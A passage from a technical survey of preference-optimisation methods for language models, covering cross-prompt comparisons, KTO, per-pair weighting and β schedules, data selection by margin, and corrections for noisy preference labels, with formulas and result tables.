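A lower effective β could also explain RPO's advantage. The weight is inside the sigmoid, so it acts like a smaller β for each comparison. In the batch of eight unrelated prompts, a same-prompt pair has a weight of 0.46, and its multiplier falls to half its starting value when the gap between the log-ratios reaches 24, compared with 11 in DPO. DPO did better in these experiments as β fell, with win rates of 58.59% at β = 0.8, 64.85% at 0.5 and 72.26% at 0.1. Yin and colleagues give no result for DPO at a lower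 β, such as 0.05, which would have helped to separate the effect of the extra comparisons from that of a lower β.

Both model families and the version of GPT-4 that judged the answers date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models, whose initial training is much stronger.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to text-to-image models in *Diffusion-RPO*. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and calculating the probability of the finished image takes too much computation, so they applied the loss at each step. They based the weights on combined embeddings of the prompt and image from CLIP, a model that represents both in the same space. They also moved the weight outside the log-sigmoid because this worked better. There, it scales a comparison's contribution to the loss without changing its effective β. In automated evaluations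 on two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, the method outperformed SFT and the image version of DPO. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on RPO, so this isn't an independent test of the idea.

### Asking people to compare answers to different prompts

RPO assumes, without collecting human judgements, that the chosen response to one prompt is better than the rejected response to another. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected such judgements in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, using Reddit summaries and the helpful part of Anthropic's data. Annotators saw two prompts with one response each and decided which response better answered its own prompt. In one example, an evasive reply to a request for chili recipes lost to a suggestion that an itchy dog might need a bath, although each had lost to another response to its own prompt.

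When one response had won its same-prompt comparison and the other had lost, the winner was preferred in only about 52% of cases and the loser in 19%, and the rest were ties. RPO's assumption would therefore have been wrong in about a quarter of the comparisons that weren't ties. Bansal and colleagues matched prompts at random, so the assumption may hold more often for the related prompts that RPO favours.

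Their training method, joint preference optimisation (JPO), keeps the form of the DPO loss but replaces the probability of the response given the prompt with the probability of the prompt and response together. The log of this joint probability is the sum of the prompt's log-probability and the response's, so each side of the margin gains an extra term:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

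If the prompts are the same, the extra terms cancel and JPO becomes DPO. Bansal and colleagues call the extra term a correction factor, and in theory it is exactly the correction that RPO lacks. A distribution over prompt-and-response combinations has a single normalising constant, which cancels in every comparison. The best such distribution multiplies each prompt's probability by *Z*(*x*) and divides by that constant, so the extra term equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus an amount that is the same for every prompt. In the two-prompt example, if both prompts start out equally likely, the easy prompt's probability rises to 0.68 and the hard one's falls to 0.32. Adding the extra terms brings both cross-prompt margins to exactly 1.

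The drawback is that training also changes how likely the model is to write each prompt, which has no obvious use when users supply the prompts. This could even make the responses worse, because the model can widen a margin by making the preferred response's prompt more probable.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preferences from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also judged the trained model's responses against those in the datasets. The win rates are averages over three training runs and three sampling temperatures.

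| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO used both same-prompt and cross-prompt preferences, so it had about twice as many comparisons as DPO. On summaries, Bansal and colleagues also trained JPO on an equal mixture of the two kinds, with the same total number of comparisons as DPO, and it still reached 71.9%. With cross-prompt preferences alone, it reached 71.7%. The extra data therefore explain little of JPO's gain over DPO. However, KTO, which used no cross-prompt labels, came within 1.5 points of JPO on this task.

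On AlpacaEval 2, JPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.8 points higher than DPO's. For that experiment, Bansal and colleagues matched chosen and rejected responses from different UltraFeedback prompts, as RPO does, without having anyone label the cross-prompt comparisons.

Some comparisons between responses to different prompts make little sense. Bansal and colleagues give the example of pairing a request for a fried rice recipe with a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, where annotators might prefer one answer because of its prompt. Annotators also agreed less often when the prompts differed, on 62% of summary comparisons compared with 69% when the prompt was the same. For dialogue, the difference was only about one percentage point.

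Cross-prompt labels are easier to justify when developers train a separate reward model, because it outputs a score directly and has no *Z*(*x*) to cancel. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) found no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and gave a theoretical argument that comparing across prompts can be better.

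### Training without pairs

KTO needs only a label on each response saying whether it is desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. For a response with log-ratio *h*, the loss is

$$\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(h-z_0))\right]\ \text{if desirable},\qquad \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-h))\right]\ \text{if undesirable}$$

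Training pushes desirable responses above the reference point *z*₀ and undesirable ones below it, with λ_D and λ_U setting the weight of each kind. With β = 0.1, *z*₀ = 0.5 and both weights at 1, a desirable response with a log-ratio of +2 and an undesirable one with −1 are both 1.5 from the reference point on the right side, so each has a loss of 0.463. Unlike in DPO, the gradient becomes small for responses far from the reference point on the wrong side as well as the right side.

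In theory, *z*₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for the given prompt. Subtracting it also removes *Z*(*x*), because the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, and for the best policy this average contains the same −log *Z*(*x*) as each individual log-ratio. The result measures how much better a response is than the policy's average response to the same prompt.

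Sampling new responses to estimate *z*₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they replace it with zero. All the prompts in the batch then share one reference point, so differences in *Z*(*x*) no longer cancel. The estimate is still useful, since removing *z*₀ lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5% to 49.5% in their experiment with Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

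KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its data came from splitting up preference pairs. In the Zephyr experiment, which used UltraFeedback, DPO scored 40.0% on GSM8K, while KTO scored 50.0% even with only one response kept per prompt, which halved the data and left no pairs.

In a similar test on Open Assistant data, with GPT-4 as judge, Mistral 7B had a win rate of 60.0% with DPO and 65.2% with KTO on all the responses. With KTO on one response per prompt, it had a win rate of 63.1%, even though this used 72% less data. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.7 points, so they overlap. KTO also tolerates a shortage of desirable responses. With Llama 7B, the researchers discarded 90% of them, raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and still got better results than DPO did with the full data.

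*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends this kind of training to language models that generate text by gradual denoising. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when responses are already labelled simply as good or bad, especially if one label is much more common. When the data contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, they consider the choice less clear, and expect DPO to do better if the preferences are consistent and contain few errors.

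## How can some pairs count more than others?

Standard DPO gives every pair the same weight when it averages the loss, whether the two responses differ in safety or only in wordiness. A developer can instead multiply a pair's loss by a number, give the pair its own β or minimum margin, or drop the pair, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

### Weights outside and inside the loss

Let Δ be the gap between a pair's two log-ratios, *h*_w − *h*_l, so that the margin is βΔ. A weight ω can multiply the pair's loss, or it can go inside the logistic function, where it multiplies β:

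$$-\,\omega\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad-\log\sigma(\omega\beta\Delta)$$

At the first training step, both ways of weighting a pair have the same effect. Every log-ratio is 0, so both scale the pair's gradient by ωβ/2, and a weight of 0.5 halves the gradient.

Weighting a pair's loss and weighting the margin inside the loss have effects that diverge as Δ grows, where Δ is the chosen response's log-probability gain over the reference model minus the rejected response's, and the margin is βΔ. Suppose the labels favour the chosen response 90% of the time, matching people's preferences, and β = 0.1. Training on this comparison settles where σ(βΔ) = 0.9, which requires a margin of about 2.2 and so a Δ of about 22. Multiplying the loss by 0.5 doesn't change that target, because it scales the loss from labels for and against the response equally. Applying the same weight inside the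 loss halves β, so a margin of 2.2 requires a Δ of about 44, which doubles the target even though the weight was meant to make the pair count less.

The table shows how strongly a single labelled pair pushes on the policy as Δ grows, with β = 0.1.

| Δ | No weight | 0.5 on the loss | 0.5 inside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 22 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
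| 44 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0050 |

Once Δ passes about 18, the pair with the weight inside the loss pushes harder than a pair with no weight at all.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *SP²DPO* that no set of fixed weights on the loss can reproduce the effect of giving pairs different values of β. Each weight would have to equal the ratio of the pair's gradient under its own β to its gradient under a shared β, and that ratio changes with Δ. RPO applies its prompt-similarity weights inside the loss, while Diffusion-RPO applies them outside it.

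### Favouring pairs the model might have written

Developers who reuse other models' responses can give more weight to pairs that resemble the policy's own output. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO* (short for weighted preference optimisation), imagine sampling pairs from the current policy endlessly and keeping those that happen to appear in the dataset with a label. Each labelled pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. WPO therefore multiplies the pair's loss by a version of that product:

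$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\omega(x,y_w)\,\omega(x,y_l)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right]$$

The raw probability of a long response is too small to use and varies enormously between pairs. WPO averages over tokens instead, and compares each token's probability with what is typical at that position:

$$\omega(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)^2}\right)$$

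Here |*y*| is the number of tokens, and every probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and gives the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. For example, if the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.46 and the ratios are 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. Without the denominator, WPO would give the policy's own responses lower weights wherever several continuations are about equally likely. Training recalculates the weights as the policy changes but treats them as constants in the gradient, so the policy can't reduce its loss by shrinking the weights.

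Zhou and colleagues compared WPO with DPO on two models. They trained each model on either binarized UltraFeedback pairs or new pairs chosen from six responses, five by the model itself and one by GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Source of responses | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 24.4% |
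| Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Own and GPT-4 Turbo | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own and GPT-4 Turbo | 44.2% | 45.8% |

If WPO works by compensating for off-policy text, it should help less when the model writes most of the responses. This held for Llama but not for Mistral. The denominator mattered too, since without it Mistral's win rate on UltraFeedback was only 22.0%.

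WPO's weights don't fully correct for which model wrote the responses. An exact correction would divide the policy's probability of a response by the probability under the model that wrote it, but WPO uses only the policy's probability. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises WPO as an incorrect off-policy correction, but reports that it consistently improved on DPO.

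Most of WPO's benefit came from weighting by the rejected responses. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as full WPO, while using only the chosen response's probability usually did worse than DPO. Cai and colleagues found nearly the opposite in programming, where improbable rejected responses were slightly more useful. One possible reason for WPO's result is that lowering a rejected response's probability also lowers the pair's weight, so the pair affects training less once the response has become unlikely. This would limit the damage from continuing to suppress text the model no longer writes, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it separately.

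### Favouring pairs that keep the original meaning

*Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also puts a weight on the loss, but for a specialised task. A language model rewrites a user's prompt so that an image generator will produce a better picture. Both responses in a pair are rewritten prompts, and the chosen one is the prompt whose image scored higher. A rewrite can win by producing an attractive picture of something the user didn't ask for, so Sem-DPO gives less weight to pairs whose chosen rewrite has drifted from the original:

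$$\omega=\exp\left(-\alpha\,d(x,y_w)\right)$$

Here *d* is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original prompt and the chosen rewrite, and α sets how sharply the weight falls as *d* increases. With α = 8, a distance of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.67, and a distance of 0.3 gives 0.09. A frozen embedding model supplies the distances before training starts.

Across three sets of test prompts and three language models, Mohamed and colleagues report that Sem-DPO scores 8–12% higher than DPO on CLIP similarity, which measures how well the image matches the original prompt, and 5–9% higher on predicted human preference. The detailed results in an earlier preprint by Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025) show smaller gains in CLIP similarity over DPO, of about 2%, 6% and 7% on the three test sets of 200 prompts each, with Qwen 1.5B as the rewriter. Still, DPO's rewrites matched the user's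 request less well than the unedited prompts did on all three sets, and Sem-DPO's matched it slightly better.

The preprint also includes a proof, using the triangle inequality, that the distance from the original prompt to the image can't exceed the distance from the original prompt to the rewrite plus the distance from the rewrite to the image. This is true of any rewrite, including one by DPO, so it doesn't show that the weights keep rewrites close to the original. The experiments are better evidence of that, but they also show that the weighting can be too strong, because all the scores fell when α was 10 or more and few pairs retained much weight.

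### Changing β during training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, first tested how the best β depends on the data. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They called the original pairs low-gap because the two responses are often close in quality. They made high-gap pairs by replacing the rejected response with one from a small fine-tuned model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap pairs, but a higher β helped on high-gap pairs.

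Wu and colleagues conclude that easily distinguished pairs should be treated with caution. In the high-gap pairs, the preferred and rejected responses also came from different kinds of author. Wang and colleagues found in safety training that such a difference can let a model learn to recognise the author's style. With a higher β, the updates from each pair shrink sooner, which would limit how much of that style the model learns.

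β-DPO adjusts β for each batch according to the average margin of its pairs:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}}=\beta_0\left[1+\alpha\left(\bar M-M_0\right)\right]$$

Here β₀ is the usual setting, *M̄* is the batch's average margin, *M*₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α controls the size of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, β is 0.15 for a batch whose average margin is one point above the running average and 0.05 for a batch one point below it.

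The method also trains on only 80% of each batch, sampled at random with a higher probability for pairs whose margins are near the running average. Wu and colleagues reason that the model has little left to learn from a pair with a very large margin, and that a pair with a very negative margin may be mislabelled.

On Anthropic's data, β-DPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing β without filtering gave 55.2%, and filtering with a fixed β gave 53.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral 7B and from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B.

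Applying the same formula to each pair separately made results worse. When 40% of the pairs were high-gap, the win rate was 29.2% with DPO, 34.9% with a β for each batch and 16.8% with a β for each pair. Wu and colleagues found that per-pair adjustment spread the margins out and gave some pairs extreme values of β. With α = 0.5, the formula gives a negative β to any pair whose margin is more than two points below the running average, and training then favours the rejected response unless the developer sets a floor for β. Averaging over a batch makes such extremes much less likely.

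### Setting each pair's β in advance

SP²DPO avoids this instability by fixing each pair's β before training. A teacher model reads the two responses and records the main kind of difference between them (safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, reasoning, helpfulness or style). It also rates the size of the difference and its confidence in the label, both from 0 to 1. Then

$$\beta_i=0.03+0.27\times\text{size}\times\text{confidence}$$

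A large, certain difference (size 0.8, confidence 0.9) gets a β of about 0.22, while a small, doubtful one (size 0.2, confidence 0.5) gets about 0.06. The category isn't part of the formula and only helps developers inspect the data. In the default version, three teacher models each annotate every pair under three prompts, and the method combines their ratings.

Both SP²DPO and β-DPO raise β as the difference between the responses grows, but for opposite reasons. He and colleagues want large, certain differences to have more influence, while Wu and colleagues want more cautious updates on pairs with wide gaps. A higher β has both effects, but at different stages of training. At the first step, a pair with β = 0.3 pushes the policy ten times as hard as one with β = 0.03. Once Δ passes about 10, the pair with the lower β pushes harder. If people prefer the chosen response 90% of the time in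 both pairs, the target Δ is about 7 for the first pair and 73 for the second. With enough training, a schedule that gives trivial preferences a low β to limit their influence would therefore let them move the policy ten times as far as large ones.

He et al. trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. For standard DPO, they tried β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept the best result. They also tested random values of β between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

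| Model | Before DPO | DPO, best β | Random β for each pair | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.81% | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96% | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.68% | 32.57% | – | – | 31.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65% | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The default version beat random values on all three models where both were tested, so the teachers' ratings are informative. But it never beat standard DPO with a well-chosen β. The best version beat it on two models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, but He et al. picked that version by its score on the same benchmark, from more candidates than the three they tried for DPO. SP²DPO's main advantage is that developers don't have to search for a good β, though they do have to pay for the annotations.

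### Requiring a minimum margin

Instead of changing β, a developer can require some pairs to reach a larger margin than others. Subtracting a required margin *m* inside the loss gives −log σ(βΔ − *m*). With *m* = 1 and β = 0.1, the pair's initial gradient grows by nearly half, and the target Δ in the 90% example rises from 22 to 32. The pair therefore counts for more both early and late in training, which changing β can't achieve.

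Setting *m* normally requires numerical scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use a simpler judgement. An annotator sees two labelled pairs, possibly with different prompts, and says in which one the chosen response wins by more. The margin of the weaker preference then becomes the required margin for the stronger one:

$$-\log\sigma\left(M_{\mathrm{strong}}-M_{\mathrm{weak}}\right)$$

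Suppose the stronger preference has a margin of 0.3 and the weaker one has a margin of 0.5. Standard DPO would scale the stronger pair's gradient by 0.43, but DPO-PoP scales it by 0.55 because the stronger preference should have the larger margin. Training treats the weaker pair's margin as a constant, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. For stability, DPO-PoP limits the required margin to a fixed range and calculates it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

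Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO-PoP on Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback pairs. In one experiment they derived the comparisons from the dataset's scores, and in another they had GPT-4.1 make them for a sample of 5,000 pairs. They also used the quality gap directly, either as a weight on the loss or as a required margin. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over six runs.

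| Method | All pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.74% | 7.66% |
| Quality gap as a weight on the loss | 10.99% | 8.09% |
| Quality gap as the required margin | 12.40% | 10.40% |
| DPO-PoP, pairs matched at random | 14.24% | 11.07% |

Using the quality gap as a required margin worked better than using it as a weight in both experiments, though the confidence intervals overlap on the full dataset. Setting the required margin to 1 for every pair left the full-data result at 11.74%, so the benefit depended on setting larger margins for some pairs than for others.

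DPO-PoP also changes how often each pair contributes. Each comparison between two pairs updates the model only on the stronger one. With random matching, the strongest pair in the dataset is therefore used for an update in every comparison it enters, a middling pair in about half and the weakest in none. When Chittepu and colleagues instead made every pair the stronger one equally often, the full-data win rate was only 12.30%. Much of DPO-PoP's gain may therefore come from training more often on strong preferences.

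### Weighting tokens within a pair

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a longer response has more terms. Suppose training raises every token's log-ratio by 0.02. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, Δ rises by 2 only because the chosen response is longer. Weighting the tokens can remove this effect and direct training towards particular parts of the responses.

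Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, do both. Their method, OTPO, replaces Δ with

$$\sum_i\omega_i^{w}\,q_i^{w}-\sum_j\omega_j^{l}\,q_j^{l}$$

where *q* is a token's log-ratio and the superscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses. To set the weights, OTPO matches tokens in one response with tokens in the other that have similar internal representations. Optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, determines the matching. Tokens with close counterparts get more weight, and the weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter one.

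Li and colleagues argue that the parts both responses share are more likely to answer the question. Jiang and colleagues' BMC takes the opposite approach and gives extra weight to tokens that differ. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also treats shared content as a problem, on the hypothesis that it makes the training signal ambiguous.

The results do little to settle this, because most of OTPO's gain came from equalising the total weights. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the best and worst of five of its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. DPO gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.1%. Giving all tokens in the longer response the same reduced weight raised this to 52.6%, and OTPO's token matching raised it only slightly further, to 53.4%. OTPO's answers were about a sixth shorter than DPO's, and its raw win rate was lower, at 47.6% compared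 with 51.5%. On the three other combinations of model and dataset, OTPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.5 to 1.7 points above DPO's.

### Dropping pairs the model has outgrown

Filtered DPO gives some pairs a weight of zero. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue that poor chosen responses do more damage than good rejected ones. Raising the probability of a poor response takes probability from better ones, but lowering the probability of one good response leaves many others.

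Before each epoch, the current model writes a response to every prompt, and a reward model scores both that response and the chosen one. If the current model's response scores higher, the method removes the pair for the rest of training. As the model improves, a chosen response therefore needs a higher score for its pair to stay. The reward model can be small, and it can learn from the same preference data, so the method needs no extra labels.

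In a test on Anthropic's data, a quarter of the responses came from the original dataset and the fine-tuned model generated the rest. Filtering raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate against the fine-tuned model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness, with GPT-4o as judge. In another experiment, filtered DPO on a mixture of high- and low-quality pairs did about as well as standard DPO on high-quality pairs alone, though filtered DPO could train for up to twice as many epochs.

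The rule is probably too strict in some cases. It checks only whether the chosen response is better than the model's own, and ignores what the model could learn from contrasting it with the rejected response. It would therefore discard many of the weak-model pairs that Geng and colleagues found useful. Morimura and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not consider the rejected response.

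### Whether to keep large or small margins

Other methods select pairs by the margin, or gap, between the two responses' rewards, but their selection rules conflict. *Less is More* (2025) keeps pairs with large margins, combining scores from external reward models with implicit rewards. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep pairs with small implicit reward margins, which they consider more difficult. Both papers found that training on a tenth of the data, chosen by their own rule, could produce better results than training on all of it.

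*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, it samples several responses, estimates the probability that one response beats the other in each pair, and measures the variance of these probabilities. If all the responses are equally good, every probability is 0.5 and the variance is zero. If the probabilities are split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16. The paper proves that low variance limits the size of the DPO gradient, so the method favours prompts whose responses differ clearly in quality.

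Part of the disagreement comes from using "margin" for two quantities. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the quality gap, measured by an outside reward model, from the implicit margin, calculated from the policy. A large quality gap means the preference is clear, while a small implicit margin means the policy hasn't yet learned it. Their measure, alignment potential, is essentially the quality gap minus the implicit margin, so it is highest for clear preferences that the policy still has to learn. They found that selecting pairs this way worked better than using either quantity alone.

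The table applies the idea to four invented pairs, assuming both quantities are on the same scale. The last two columns show the factor that scales each pair's gradient in standard DPO and in a version that uses the quality gap as the required margin.

| Pair | Quality gap | Implicit margin | Gap minus margin | DPO | Gap as required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
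| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.3 | 2.5 | −2.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A rule that keeps pairs with large quality gaps selects A and B, and one that keeps pairs with small implicit margins selects B and C. Both select B, which also has by far the highest alignment potential. Standard DPO pushes slightly harder on C than on B because it ignores the quality gap. When the quality gap is used as the required margin, the push depends on the same difference that alignment potential measures. Required margins can therefore have a similar effect to selection, but they adjust each pair's influence gradually instead of keeping or discarding whole pairs.

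This distinction doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because *Less is More* favours pairs with a large implicit margin. A large margin can mean that the policy has already learned the preference, but it can also mean that the label agrees with what a model has learned from other pairs and is therefore probably right. A small or negative margin may mean that the pair is difficult or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues got their best filtering results on Anthropic's noisy data by discarding the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which they thought were especially likely to have reversed labels. Keeping difficult pairs makes more sense when the labels are reliable.

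Implicit margins also change throughout training, so a selection made beforehand becomes outdated. SamS, a scheduling method from 2025, instead chooses which pairs in each batch to train on based on how the model has responded to earlier training. It leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Such scheduling is worthwhile only if it is much faster than the selection rule that Oh and colleagues tested.

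## What happens when preference labels are wrong?

DPO treats the response labelled as chosen as the better one, so every way of forming pairs depends on the labels. An unexpected label isn't always an error. If 70% of people prefer one response, 30% of honest labels will favour the other, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. But labels can misrepresent the preferences that matter for three reasons. Annotators and judge models make random mistakes, the people who labelled the data may want different things from the people who use the model, and someone may change labels on purpose. Correcting for one of these problems can make another worse.

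### Random errors

Suppose a fraction ε of the labels, chosen at random, are reversed. If people prefer a response with probability *p*, the labels favour it with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. With ε = 0.2, a 90% preference appears as 74%, and the margin that fits the data falls from 2.2 to 1.05. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong and there is enough data for the errors to average out, random errors weaken preferences without reversing them.

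Most pairs have only one label, so errors can average out only across similar pairs. The DPO gradient makes this harder because it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the label. Once the policy has learned the general pattern, many of these pairs are mislabelled.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and training Pythia 2.8B on the result. With the original labels, standard DPO's implicit rewards ranked 63.6% of held-out pairs correctly. This fell to 61.3% with 20% of the labels reversed and 55.2% with 40%. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 54.4% of the time with the original labels and 49.0% with 40% reversed. The original labels already contain errors, so the results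 for them don't show how DPO performs on clean data.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) ran a more controlled test in which they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they knew every correct label. Standard DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with correct labels. With 40% of the labels reversed, the average reward dropped to 0.72 during training before recovering to 0.88.

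Changing β doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels. Wu and colleagues found that a smaller β helped when the SFT data contained poor text, but when 40% of the preference labels were reversed, it did not bring results back to the level achieved with unaltered labels.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Two corrections combine a pair's ordinary DPO loss, *L*, with the loss it would have if the label were reversed, *L*_rev. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described in 2023, adds them. Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

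$$L_{\mathrm{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L_{\mathrm{rev}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L_{\mathrm{rev}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A pair with a margin of 0.3 has a loss of 0.554, or 0.854 with its label reversed. With ε = 0.2, the conservative loss is 0.8 × 0.554 + 0.2 × 0.854, or about 0.614. The robust loss is (0.8 × 0.554 − 0.2 × 0.854)/0.6, or about 0.454.

The robust loss is unbiased, which means its average over random label errors equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Let *A* be the loss with the correct label and *B* the loss with the wrong one.

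1. With probability 1 − ε the observed label is correct, and the robust loss is ((1 − ε)*A* − ε*B*)/(1 − 2ε).
2. With probability ε it is wrong, and the robust loss is ((1 − ε)*B* − ε*A*)/(1 − 2ε).
3. In the average, the two *B* terms cancel. The *A* terms add up to *A* × ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals *A*.

In the example, the robust loss is 0.454 if the label is correct and 0.954 if it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.454 + 0.2 × 0.954 = 0.554, which matches the standard DPO loss on the correct label. The conservative loss averages 0.650, further from 0.554 than the standard DPO average of 0.614. On average, the conservative loss equals the standard DPO loss on data with an error rate of 2ε(1 − ε), which is 32% here.

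Conservative DPO limits the influence of a single label. With ε = 0.2, a pair's loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.39, and beyond that point training pushes the margin back down. Robust DPO instead increases each label's influence by adding ε/(1 − 2ε), or one third in this case, to the multiplier of every pair. This also strengthens the effect of wrong labels, so the method relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh them. If a network can memorise each pair separately, the robust loss has no minimum, because widening the margin always lowers it. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proof by limiting the size of the parameters.

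In their theory, robust DPO trained on labels with error rate ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as standard DPO needs with correct labels. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. This result applies to policies whose log-probabilities, before normalisation, are linear in fixed features.

The developer also has to know ε. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes 20%. A response that is preferred 90% of the time will be labelled as preferred 82% of the time, and the correction turns this into (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. No margin corresponds to a probability above 100%, so training widens the margin indefinitely.

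In the film-review test, where the researchers set ε to the true error rate, robust DPO kept the reward at 0.99, while conservative DPO's was 0.83, below standard DPO's. On Anthropic's data, with no added errors, ε = 0.1 worked best of the four values they tried. At that setting, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the SFT model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for standard DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. These results suggest that the original data contain errors, though the best-performing ε doesn't measure how many.

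### Discounting pairs with a high loss

Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, doesn't need an error rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels the policy finds improbable:

$$L_{\mathrm{Dr}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-L/\beta'\right)\right]$$

In the gradient, each pair's weight is exp(−*L*/β′), where *L* is the pair's loss, divided by the batch average of exp(−*L*/β′). A smaller β′ shifts more weight from high-loss pairs to low-loss pairs. In a batch of two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 with the default β′ of 1, but about 2 and 0 with β′ = 0.1.

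The table shows the factor that multiplies β in each pair's gradient for a batch of five pairs, with ε = 0.2 and β′ = 1. A negative margin means the policy ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

| Margin | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| −0.3 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
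| 3.0 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

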